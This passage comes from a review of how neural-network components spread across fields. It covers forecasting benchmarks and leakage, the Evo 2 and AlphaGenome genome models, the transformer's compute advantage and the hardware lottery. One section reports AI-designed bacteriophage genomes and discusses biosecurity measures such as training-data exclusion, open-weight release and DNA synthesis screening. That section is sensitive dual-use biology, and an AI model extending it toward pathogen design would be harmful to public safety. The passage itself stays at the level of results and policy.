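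Its training time is a much stronger objection, since training Time-LLM on the weather data took 3,003 minutes, compared with about two minutes for the simplified versions. The text pretraining did not seem to help either. When Tan and colleagues trained CALF's language model from random weights, it had the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons, compared with 3 for the original method. Web-trained weights did help RT-2 with unfamiliar robot tasks, but those tasks involved objects and words that the web describes, whereas hourly electricity readings have little in common with sentences. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed and warns that such tests mislead if the preprocessing or tuning changes too.

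### Papers ahead of performance

Between 2019 and mid-2022, leading conferences published at least six transformer designs for long forecasts. Linear models beat all five that Zeng and colleagues tested. Counting those papers to measure the spread of forecasting ability would have dated it up to three years too early. GitHub stars, which programmers give to projects they like, were no better a guide, since the three language-model forecasters had 1,245 between them.

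A component can become common in a field's papers before it works there if researchers compare new designs mainly with each other and with weak baselines. Weather forecasters largely avoided this because they had agreed on a strong baseline, ECMWF's physics-based forecast, before the first transformer weather models appeared.

### Forecasters pretrained on numbers

Pretraining on time series was a more lasting response to the linear models. Chronos converts each value into one of a fixed set of tokens and learns to predict the next token, as a language model does. Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, has 330 million parameters and takes its input in patches of 32 time steps. Ebrahim and El-Kotory report in *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) that TimesFM-3's training data contain more than a trillion time points, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and synthetic series.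 Both models can forecast a new series without training on it.

On broad benchmarks these models have a large lead. *fev-bench* (2025) compares each method's error with that of the seasonal naive forecast. On the benchmark's smaller version, Chronos-2 cut the error by 40.4 percent and an automatic form of ETS cut it by 2.3 percent, so Chronos-2's error was about 39 percent lower than that of ETS. For forecasts that include a range of uncertainty, Chronos-2 cut the error by 51.1 percent, while ETS did 9.4 percent worse than seasonal naive. Some tasks in the full benchmark supply related series that Chronos-2 can use and ETS cannot, so Chronos-2's lead comes partly from having more data.

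Strong forecasting performance doesn't depend entirely on attention either. TiRex, which had the second-highest win rate for forecasts with uncertainty, uses a descendant of the LSTM. Sepp Hochreiter is one of TiRex's developers. Pretraining on many series may matter more than the choice of component.

Rankings among the pretrained models are less stable. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, assembled 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that three sizes of the Toto 2.0 model took the top places on these datasets, ahead of Chronos-2 and a pretrained descendant of PatchTST. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LiveHouse-TS*, scored forecasts of events that had not yet happened. The table gives average ranks (1 is best) among 12 methods on ten datasets in June 2026, using RMSE for single-value forecasts and CRPS for forecasts with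 uncertainty.

| Method | Rank by RMSE | Rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.00 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models consistently outperform statistical ones. Most did, but TimesFM-2.5 ranked below ARIMA on CRPS and Toto-1.0 came last on RMSE. The test also covered only one month. In four weekly CRPS rankings that followed, a different model came first each week, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, both of which had done poorly on CRPS in June.

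Statistical methods remain competitive on short, regular series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, each with 24 to 200 past values, and compared forecasts 12 steps ahead. Automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24 percent more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal data that matched ARIMA's assumptions and covered at least four cycles. Unlike TimesFM-3, ARIMA was given the length of the cycle. For products that sell only occasionally, TimesFM-3 was no better than simple benchmarks.

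TimesFM-3's advantage was robustness. Its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in every scenario, while each statistical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one scenario. This makes TimesFM-3 a sensible default for someone with thousands of varied series and no time to study each one. However, its weights carry a non-commercial licence, so a retailer could not use them to plan its stock.

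### Test data in the training set

Pretrained forecasting models learn from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite a count in which only about 6 percent of 401 evaluation datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. Leakage can also be indirect, for example when a model has trained on data from a nearby sensor that recorded the same storm. In October 2025, *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* described the size of this indirect effect as largely unknown.

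In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured direct leakage for Chronos. They matched 299 stretches of rainfall records, day by day, to the model's training files, and compared its loss on them with its loss on records from similar gauges outside those files. Chronos did slightly worse on the rainfall it had trained on. After adjusting for difficulty, they estimated that leakage lowered the loss by at most 5 to 6 percent. A second experiment helps explain why. When they planted copies of series in the training data of several models, most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures before their forecasts of those series noticeably improved. Chronos had probably seen each day of the rainfall records about once.

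The error measures differ, but an effect of this size could hardly explain a 39 percent lead over ETS. *fev-bench* also lists no overlap between its tasks and Chronos-2's training data, compared with 30 percent for Moirai-2.0. Still, rainfall is only one kind of series, and other models may benefit more from overlap. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment from *GIFT-Eval* (2024) in which the original Moirai, whose training data overlapped with the benchmark, did better on most of the affected datasets than a version retrained without the overlap.

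Testing on data from after a model's training avoids leakage, and the evidence from such tests is less favourable to the pretrained models. On 101 macroeconomic series from after the documented training period, Ebrahim and El-Kotory found no statistically significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods. The absence of leakage may not explain the weaker result, since economic series are often short and have few of the daily and weekly cycles that a large model can exploit.

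## Genomes: other components and a sensitive capability

Genomes are also sequences, written in four letters (A, C, G and T) that stand for chemical units called nucleotides. At about three billion letters, a human genome is far longer than the series in forecasting benchmarks. Attention reached the field by 2021, when Enformer added transformer layers to a convolutional network to predict gene activity, so the transfer lag was at most four and a half years. Two newer models, Evo 2 and AlphaGenome, still use attention but also rely heavily on convolution.

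### Why length strains attention

A gene's activity depends partly on enhancers, stretches of DNA that can lie far from the gene they affect. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues note in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) that 465 of 471 experimentally confirmed enhancer-gene pairs fit within a million letters of DNA. A model with a much shorter input will miss some of these connections.

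Full attention over a million letters is impractical because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the input length. Each head would compute a trillion scores in every layer, compared with a million for an input of 1,000 letters.

Image and time-series models shorten their inputs by grouping pixels or readings into patches. This is riskier with DNA, since a change to a single letter can cause disease. Earlier models therefore could not combine long inputs with single-letter predictions. According to Avsec and colleagues, SpliceAI and similar networks made predictions for single letters but processed at most about 10,000 letters at a time. Enformer processed roughly 200,000 letters but made one prediction for each block of 128, and its successor Borzoi processed roughly 500,000 and made one for each block of 32.

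### Evo 2 and long convolutions

The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025, working with Nvidia and several universities. The model learns to predict the next letter of DNA, as a language model predicts the next token. Most of its layers use a form of convolution from *Hyena*, a language-modelling project. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) describes Hyena as the first attention-free convolutional design to match the quality of GPT-style models, with 20 percent less computation.

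For one entry of the token vectors, the core of such a layer computes

y_t = q_t (h₀k_t v_t + h₁k_{t−1}v_{t−1} + h₂k_{t−2}v_{t−2} + …)

The network computes q, k and v from the input, much as attention does. The filter h gives each earlier letter a weight that depends only on how far back it is. Suppose the filter is (1, 0.5, 0.25) and the last three products of k and v are 4, 0 and 8, with 8 the most recent. The weighted sum is 8 + 0 + 1 = 9. The output is this sum multiplied by q_t, so it is 9 if q_t is 1 and 0 if q_t is 0. The filter stays the same after training, but the output still depends on the content of the sequence because q, k and v do.

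The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, can calculate these sums for all n positions in roughly n log₂ n operations. For a million letters, that is about 20 million operations, ignoring constant factors, compared with a trillion attention scores.

*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes Evo 2's architecture, StripedHyena 2. It alternates convolutional filters that span about 7 letters, about 128 letters, and the whole sequence. A short formula generates the longest filter, so the network doesn't need a separate parameter for each of a million distances. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, including five attention layers. Convolution works well for local patterns and for filtering out noise, whereas attention is better at retrieving a particular item from far away. Residual connections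 surround both kinds of layer.

Ku and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different mixtures of layers on 400 billion letters of DNA. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is 4 for a model that guesses evenly among the four letters and 1 for a model that predicts every letter correctly with certainty.

| Layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 3.09 |
| Long convolutions, some attention | 2.87 |
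| Short and long convolutions, some attention | 2.88 |
| Short, medium and long convolutions, some attention | 2.83 |

The differences in perplexity are larger than they look, because each letter carries at most 2 bits of uncertainty. A model with a perplexity of 3.09 removes 0.37 bits, and one with a perplexity of 2.83 removes 0.50, about a third more. StripedHyena 2 also trained 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as the team's optimised transformer. But Ku and colleagues built both StripedHyena 2 and the transformer, and a team that specialises in transformers might narrow the gap.

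The hybrid reduces the computation attention requires but does not eliminate it. At full length, each letter attends to itself and every earlier letter, so each head in the five attention layers still computes about half a trillion scores. Evo 2's developers therefore began training on stretches of 8,192 letters and lengthened them later, using methods that language-model developers had devised for rotary positions. Perplexity fell from 2.78 with about 32,000 letters of context to 2.60 with a million, which suggests that distant letters helped.

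The training data grew even more than the context. Evo 1, the previous model, was trained on about 300 billion letters from bacteria and other simple single-celled organisms (Stanford University, 2025). Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion letters from over 128,000 genomes, including those of humans and plants (Arc Institute, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, 2025). Training Evo 2 took several months on more than 2,000 Nvidia processors.

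### AlphaGenome: attention on a shortened sequence

AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, also reads about a million letters, but it learns from laboratory measurements of human and mouse cells instead of predicting the next letter. It follows the U-Net pattern described earlier for medical scans:

1. Convolutional layers detect local patterns and shorten the sequence until each position represents 128 letters.
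2. Transformer blocks relate the remaining 8,192 positions to each other. This takes about 67 million scores per head, a sixteen-thousandth of the number that single letters would require.
3. More convolutional layers restore the original length, while skip connections bring back fine detail from the first stage.
4. Output layers predict 5,930 sets of measurements for humans or 1,128 for mice, covering gene activity, how tightly the cell packs its DNA, and other properties.

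The convolutional and transformer layers also have residual connections. Avsec and colleagues found that networks trained on inputs of a million letters outperformed those trained on inputs of 32,000 or fewer, and that accuracy fell as they shortened the input. Their main ablations varied the length, the resolution and the kinds of measurement, so they don't measure how much of the accuracy comes from attention.

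### Predicting the effects of mutations

More than 98 percent of the genetic variation observed in humans lies outside the parts of genes that encode proteins, where protein models are of little use. Both genome models estimate a mutation's effect by comparing the original sequence with the changed one. With Evo 2, the usual score is

score = log p(changed sequence) − log p(original sequence)

where p is the probability the model assigns to a sequence. A strongly negative score means that evolution rarely produces such a change, which often means that the change is harmful. AlphaGenome predicts the laboratory measurements for both sequences and takes the difference, so its output also indicates what the mutation might do, such as reduce a gene's activity in the liver.

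AlphaGenome matched or beat the strongest available rival on 25 of 26 tests of this kind. The table shows some of the results. Splicing is the step in which a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of its copy of a gene. Higher scores mean greater accuracy, and the maximum is 1 or 100 percent.

| Task | AlphaGenome | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a mutation raises or lowers gene activity (AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.75 (Borzoi) |
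| Size of the effect on gene activity (rank correlation) | 0.49 | 0.39 (Borzoi) |
| Share of known effects found when 90 percent of the predicted directions are right | 41% | 19% (Borzoi) |
| Harmful splicing mutations away from splice sites (auPRC) | 0.66 | 0.64 (Pangolin) |
| Splicing mutations tested in a laboratory assay (auPRC) | 0.51 | 0.54 (Pangolin) |

The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The auPRC measures how well a model finds positive cases without raising false alarms.

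AlphaGenome clearly outperforms Borzoi, which also covers many kinds of measurement, but only narrowly beats Pangolin, which specialises in splicing and won the last test. Its breadth is also useful because one model replaces several. In linking enhancers to genes, it came within 1 percent of a model trained specifically for that task. It still struggles with enhancers more than 100,000 letters away and with differences between tissues. Avsec and colleagues have not yet tested it on individual people's genomes, where such models are known to be weak.

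The evidence for Evo 2 is harder to interpret. Arc reports over 90 percent accuracy in separating benign from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer. That figure depends on the mix of mutations, because if nine in ten were benign, calling every mutation benign would also score 90 percent. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* summarises a test on farm animals that shows a related problem. The model's AUROC was 0.921 across all mutations but 0.844 among mutations of the same type, so part of the higher score came from telling types apart.

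The interpretability company Goodfire trained a small classifier on a larger model's internal vectors and reports a much higher AUROC, 0.997, on 839,000 mutations from the public archive ClinVar. ClinVar's labels partly reflect earlier computational predictions, so they may be easier to reproduce than new laboratory results. Nature's *Mutating every DNA letter of a genome shows surprising effects* reported in September 2026 that leading AI models failed to predict the effects of mutations throughout a virus's genome. High scores on familiar human mutations evidently don't reliably predict performance on an unfamiliar genome.

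Researchers have adopted both models quickly. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* uses AlphaGenome to examine five mutations linked to an inflammatory disease of the spine. Others have applied Evo 2 to Alzheimer's risk or compressed it into Evo2HiC, a model of how DNA folds that needs about a five-hundredth of the time and memory. These are research uses, consistent with the prediction in *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, a commentary from April 2025, that biologists would adopt such models well before clinics did.

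### Working bacteriophages

A model that predicts the next letter can also generate new sequences. The same commentary pointed out that nobody had yet made any of Evo 2's generated genomes in a laboratory, and that many tests of its output resembled tests of recall. A preprint made the first point out of date five months later.

Brian Hie of Stanford and the Arc Institute led a team that used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people, animals or plants. *Science* published the study in August 2026. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the team successfully made 285 of the designs, and that 16 of them, about 6 percent, reproduced and killed their bacterial host. Some outcompeted phiX174, the natural phage used for comparison, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become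 resistant to phiX174. Doctors may eventually use such phages to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

The novelty of these viruses is disputed. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026) compares the model to one that has read many copies of a famous poem and then produces a slightly altered version. The objection has merit, because phiX174 has only 11 genes and the models had learned from thousands of related phages. The experiments are good evidence that a model can alter a well-studied virus and keep it working, but much weaker evidence that it could design an unfamiliar one. The blogger also doubts the work's medical value and thinks researchers should stop it.

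### What Arc left out of the training data

Arc kept phages in Evo 2's training data but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Arc wanted to keep the model from becoming useful for designing human pathogens. It reports that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and at predicting the effects of their mutations. In Arc's safety tests, the proteins the model generated for such viruses were "effectively random".

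The developers ran these tests themselves, and Arc expects future models to need further safeguards. Outside specialists generally treat exclusion as one measure among several. In a commentary published with the phage study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for laws requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, instead of relying on voluntary safeguards. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers biological data, AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate parts of prevention, and also has chapters on detecting and responding to outbreaks.

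It is difficult to measure how much any of this reduces the danger. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity test results are from an estimate of real-world risk. A poor score on viral proteins shows that a model lacks one ability, but the risk also depends on who is trying to cause harm, what other resources they have and whether they could make what they designed.

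Physically making a generated genome remains a substantial obstacle, because the genome is only a string of letters until a laboratory turns it into DNA and tests it in living cells. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity concerned with genetics, reports that Evo 2's developers see this as a major limitation, since making large DNA molecules and inserting them into cells is slow and expensive. Even when an expert team worked with a small, familiar virus, 269 of the 285 phage designs failed.

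### The dispute over open release

Arc released Evo 2's weights, training data and code. By March 2026, users had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from one public repository, and the training data over 48,000 times. Supporters of open release can point to the work on Alzheimer's disease and Evo2HiC, which other groups produced without paying for the original training. Openness also lets outsiders check a developer's results. The abilities that could help someone design a pathogen overlap with those needed for vaccines, diagnostics and phage treatments. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as its threats. Google DeepMind (2026) has set out plans with Isomorphic Labs to use AI to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

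Critics reply that the same openness helps people with bad intentions, and that it can't be reversed. A company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but a developer can't do this for copies that others have downloaded. One developer's caution also doesn't restrict what other developers do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed 480 biological models in *Biological AI models* (2026).

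*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by the research organisation GovAI, argues that AI is likely to bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, and may therefore increase the total number of accidents. It recommends stronger laboratory safety alongside measures against misuse, partly because safer laboratories would let beneficial work expand.

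Neither side has decisive evidence. The benefits of Evo 2's release are visible but mostly confined to research. The harm critics fear would be rare, so its absence so far is little evidence of how likely it is. The case for openness is stronger for a model like AlphaGenome, which mainly interprets sequences, than for one that generates whole genomes. It also depends on how well the later steps, especially DNA synthesis, are protected.

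### Safeguards in late 2026

Arc excluded viruses voluntarily, and until recently the screening of DNA orders in the United States was voluntary too. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a National Policy on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and desktop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending around mid-October 2027.

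The policy came 14 months after the phage preprint and 21 months after Evo 2's release. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology will get enough money for its part, since it has to do much of the work quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy and hoped suppliers would extend screening to all their customers, since the rule covers only researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States, and argued for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

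Congress could extend the rule beyond federal grantees. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the new system workable and notes that legislative text for a wider one already exists. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply.

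In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, biosecurity funders Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80 percent of companies selling synthetic DNA or desktop machines should screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want genetic material to remain cheap and easy to obtain for legitimate researchers, who would otherwise bear most of the cost of the safeguards.

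## Why the same components work on different data

Researchers designed attention for translation and residual connections for image recognition, yet both now help predict the weather and interpret DNA. Why they transfer affects what we should expect in the next field. If most data share some structure, a new field should be able to adopt the same components with little trouble. If people mainly notice the components that spread, the next transfer is more likely to fail than past successes suggest. The components may also spread because they make large networks easier to train, or because they suit existing chips and software.

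### Structure that real data share

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out a general-purpose learner. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen examples, if the average covers every possible way of labelling the data. Suppose a learner has seen yes-or-no labels for eight of ten items. The other two items can be labelled in four ways. Any prediction gets both labels right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so the learner averages 50 percent, the same as guessing. Many researchers have taken this as an argument for designing a separate method for each field.

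Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that this average consists almost entirely of noise. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. For a random string of n bits,

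P(K ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1−k)

Fewer than one string in a million can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string. Real data usually compress far more than that. Labels usually do too, because a trained classifier can act as a compression program. Anyone who has the inputs and the network can recover the labels by storing only the corrections to the network's predictions. On most of the tables that Goldblum and colleagues tried, the network and the corrections together took much less space than the list of labels.

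The team also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even in data they weren't designed for. They turned tables of data, such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on them. The network classified the images well, although they had no spatial structure. An untrained GPT-2 model with random weights produced simple repeating sequences far more often than irregular ones.

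This is a convincing answer to the theorem, but it explains the success of neural networks in general better than the success of attention. It fits cases where unrelated designs reached similar accuracy on the same data, as NFNets and ViTs did on photographs. It fits less well with time series, where a single linear layer beat several transformers, or with protein folding, where evolutionary information was hard to replace. Goldblum and colleagues would answer that a flexible model should also be mildly biased towards simple solutions. They combined a ViT with a small convolutional network and penalised reliance on the ViT, and the combination did well on both small and large image collections. They also acknowledge that transformers use a fixed amount of computation on each input and handle some recursive problems badly.

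### A language model applied to images and proteins

If text shares structure with other data, some of what a network learns from text should be useful for images or proteins. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and trained only the input and output layers, the position vectors, and the scale and shift in each normalisation layer. For small photographs, they trained less than 0.1 percent of the model's 124 million parameters.

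The frozen model seemed to match fully trained transformers. On CIFAR-10, a larger, 36-layer version scored 72.1 percent, compared with 70.3 percent for a fully trained three-layer transformer. In assigning proteins to one of 1,195 folds, the frozen model scored 12.7 percent, compared with 9 percent for a fully trained transformer from an earlier paper. Lu and colleagues suggested that a language model's attention layers might be suited to any kind of computation.

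Four months later, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* that the apparent tie came from the learning rate. Lu and colleagues had used 0.001 for nearly every task, just below the point where the accuracy of unfrozen models collapses. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 on four of the tasks and chose the best for each model. They also repaired ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists of digits. The original code had truncated sequences of up to 2,000 tokens to 512 and dropped the closing brackets, which made the long problems impossible to solve. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

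| Model | ListOps | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one grey pixel per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, text-trained weights | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained from text-trained weights | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

The frozen models did worse than the fully trained ones on every task, by more than 10 points on ListOps and CIFAR-10. Text training still helped the frozen model on all four tasks, which supports a weaker claim. When every weight could change, starting from text-trained weights added nearly six points on images supplied one pixel at a time and made little difference on the other tasks. Rothermel and colleagues did not rerun the protein task, which the published code didn't support, so their correction doesn't cover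 that result.

Some of the benefit may have nothing to do with language. Lu and colleagues gave a network random weights that matched only the average and spread of the trained weights in each layer. This raised its accuracy on the protein task from 9.3 to 11.0 percent, half the improvement from the full text-trained weights. But on CIFAR-10, the same change lowered accuracy from 61.7 to 56.5 percent. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence that what a network learns from text applies to other data. RT-2's gains from web-trained weights came on tasks much closer to the pretraining data.

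### Depth and scale

Residual connections have a simpler explanation, since image networks without them got worse as they got deeper. Lu and colleagues supported this with another experiment, in which they froze networks with random weights so that differences in performance came mostly from the architecture. A 12-layer LSTM recognised 11.7 percent of handwritten digits, barely better than guessing. With residual connections and position vectors it recognised 92.5 percent, about the same as a random transformer. The improved LSTM still scored lower than the transformer on CIFAR-10 (43.5 against 61.7 percent) and ListOps (16.7 against 34.3 percent), so attention also contributed. Lu and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for these runs, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain.

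The main argument for attention is that its advantage grows with compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and modern transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

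If the remaining loss L of each model falls as a power of compute, the transformer's advantage A is proportional to L^(−p), and the two measurements give

p = ln(29 / 7.9) / ln(3.4 / 2.5) ≈ 4.2

Halving the remaining loss would then multiply the advantage by about 19. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute budgets of 2017 and estimated an advantage of about 77 times. By contrast, improvements made since 2017, such as rotary positions and RMSNorm, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested, because a transformer without them improved with compute at almost the same rate as one with them.

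Small projects therefore gain much less from the transformer than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a scale of 10¹⁶ operations, which a modern graphics processor can perform in minutes, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 20. Hardware improved by a factor of about 32 over the same length of time. A researcher who tests a new architecture at a small scale could also reject one that would have helped at a larger scale.

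The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The models were tiny by current standards, and the 2017 figure lies outside the range the team tested. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers and have done little similar work on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

Published estimates of the transformer's advantage seem to conflict, partly because of a misattribution. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 times to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). But *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, estimates a gain of 7.2 times (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). The 60 probably comes from a figure of 61 that the paper quotes from Hernandez and Brown, who in 2020 compared a transformer with a 2014 translation model on English-to-French.

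Even with the correct figure, the two teams disagree about how much the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Ho and colleagues fitted one formula to about 230 published language models and assumed that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. This assumption largely prevents the formula from showing a growing advantage, and their estimate rises only from 6.6 times at 10²² operations to 7.2 times at 10²⁵. The published models also differed in their data and in how their developers tested them. Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures under matched conditions, so their experiment is better evidence that the advantage grows.

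But an LSTM is a weak baseline. Convolutional networks performed about as well as vision transformers when Google pretrained both on billions of images, and the molecular network eSEN, which has rotational symmetry built in, gained more from extra compute than less specialised designs. Scale helps explain why attention replaced older recurrent networks, but not why so many fields chose it over a good convolutional or graph network.

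### Chips, libraries and fast code

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced its title term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that suits them poorly can look like a failure for years. Hooker warned that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue research outside established directions.

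Transformers suit current chips well. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a transformer does. An LSTM has to finish each step before it starts the next, which leaves much of the chip idle.

Software adds to this advantage. The program FlashAttention computes exactly the same output as standard attention but runs faster, because it moves much less data between the processor and its memory, not because it does fewer operations. A rival layer that needs no more operations can still run more slowly if nobody has written equally good code for it. Shared libraries also make components easy to copy. Goldblum and colleagues cite a nearly state-of-the-art image network whose code fits in 280 characters using PyTorch, a standard library.

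The molecular simulations described earlier are the best example of a hardware advantage, since the plain transformer ran faster than eSEN despite being far larger. DeepSeek, by contrast, had to write special low-level code to keep mHC's computing overhead manageable. A group without programmers who could write such code might have given up on mHC.

Hardware cannot explain everything, though. Convolution suited graphics processors before the Transformer existed, so hardware does not obviously explain why vision researchers switched to attention. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) cites AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, as an idea that succeeded because those processors were available. Evo 2's mixture of convolution and attention also trained faster than an optimised transformer. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than hours, so chip speed cannot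 directly account for the transformer's lead over the LSTM. It may account for some of that lead indirectly, because transformers ran fast and so attracted years of tuning.

*Beyond Moore's Law* warns that chips built for transformers could lead developers to neglect alternatives such as diffusion models for text. Seol (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that this has already happened. Seol says the transformer's low cost on graphics processors attracted tools and investment, which lowered its cost further, until people mistook its popularity for a discovery about intelligence. Seol calls the result a monoculture, in which systems for text, images and sound share the same weaknesses. Seol does not consider mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, a source of diversity because the experts all have the same design.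 Seol would instead build separate modules for vision, hearing, memory and control, each with its own architecture, and connect them through standard interfaces.

The essay's account of how popularity and cost affect each other is plausible, but its case for separate modules rests mainly on an analogy with the brain, whose regions differ in structure, and it includes no experiment showing that such a system would work better. Seol also concedes that current brain-inspired chips don't outperform graphics processors across today's large-model workloads. The scientific models are less uniform than the word "monoculture" suggests, since GraphCast uses no attention and AlphaGenome depends heavily on convolution. The word fits language models and multimodal systems better.

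Software can also influence which hardware succeeds. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms and software for promising kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, which would also help create a market for it. The paper mentions chips designed for sparse computation, in which most of the numbers are zero.

### Modifications that did not spread

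Attention and residual connections are famous because they spread, so judging from famous examples overestimates how easily components transfer. A fair estimate must also include the failures. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the transformer in a single codebase at Google. The unmodified model had 223 million parameters, and nearly all the variants matched it in either parameter count or computation. The team tested the models on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

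Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mostly of three kinds:

- Small adjustments, such as RMSNorm and new non-linear rules in the feed-forward network. SwiGLU raised the score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 71.7 to 76.0.
- Changes that added parameters or computing time. One of them made training almost 40 percent slower.
- Designs that researchers had originally developed in the same codebase.

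The last group suggests that some improvements depend on undocumented details of the surrounding code. Narang and colleagues also considered simpler explanations. To check for programming errors, they contacted the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new versions were correct. To check for poor settings, they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. The best configuration lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. They tuned only this design, so poor settings could still explain the other disappointing results, but they argue that a useful improvement shouldn't need special settings.

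The newer comparison by Zhao and colleagues, in which only two of the modifications passed a strict statistical test, shows how easily chance can produce an apparent success. They tested 19 modifications against one baseline. If none of them had any effect, the probability that at least one would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

A field that publishes the winners of many such tests will therefore accumulate components that don't work. Modifications that had already shown promise held up better when Zhao and colleagues retrained eight of them at 3 billion parameters. One failed to train, but the other seven beat the baseline again. Their order changed, however, and the one that had led at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth. The team ran the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky baseline run could have made all seven look better than they were.

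The same selection occurred across the whole field of forecasting. Conferences published one transformer after another for long time series before anyone compared them with a linear layer. A component that works in one field also may not work in another, as ViT-5's trouble with SwiGLU shows.

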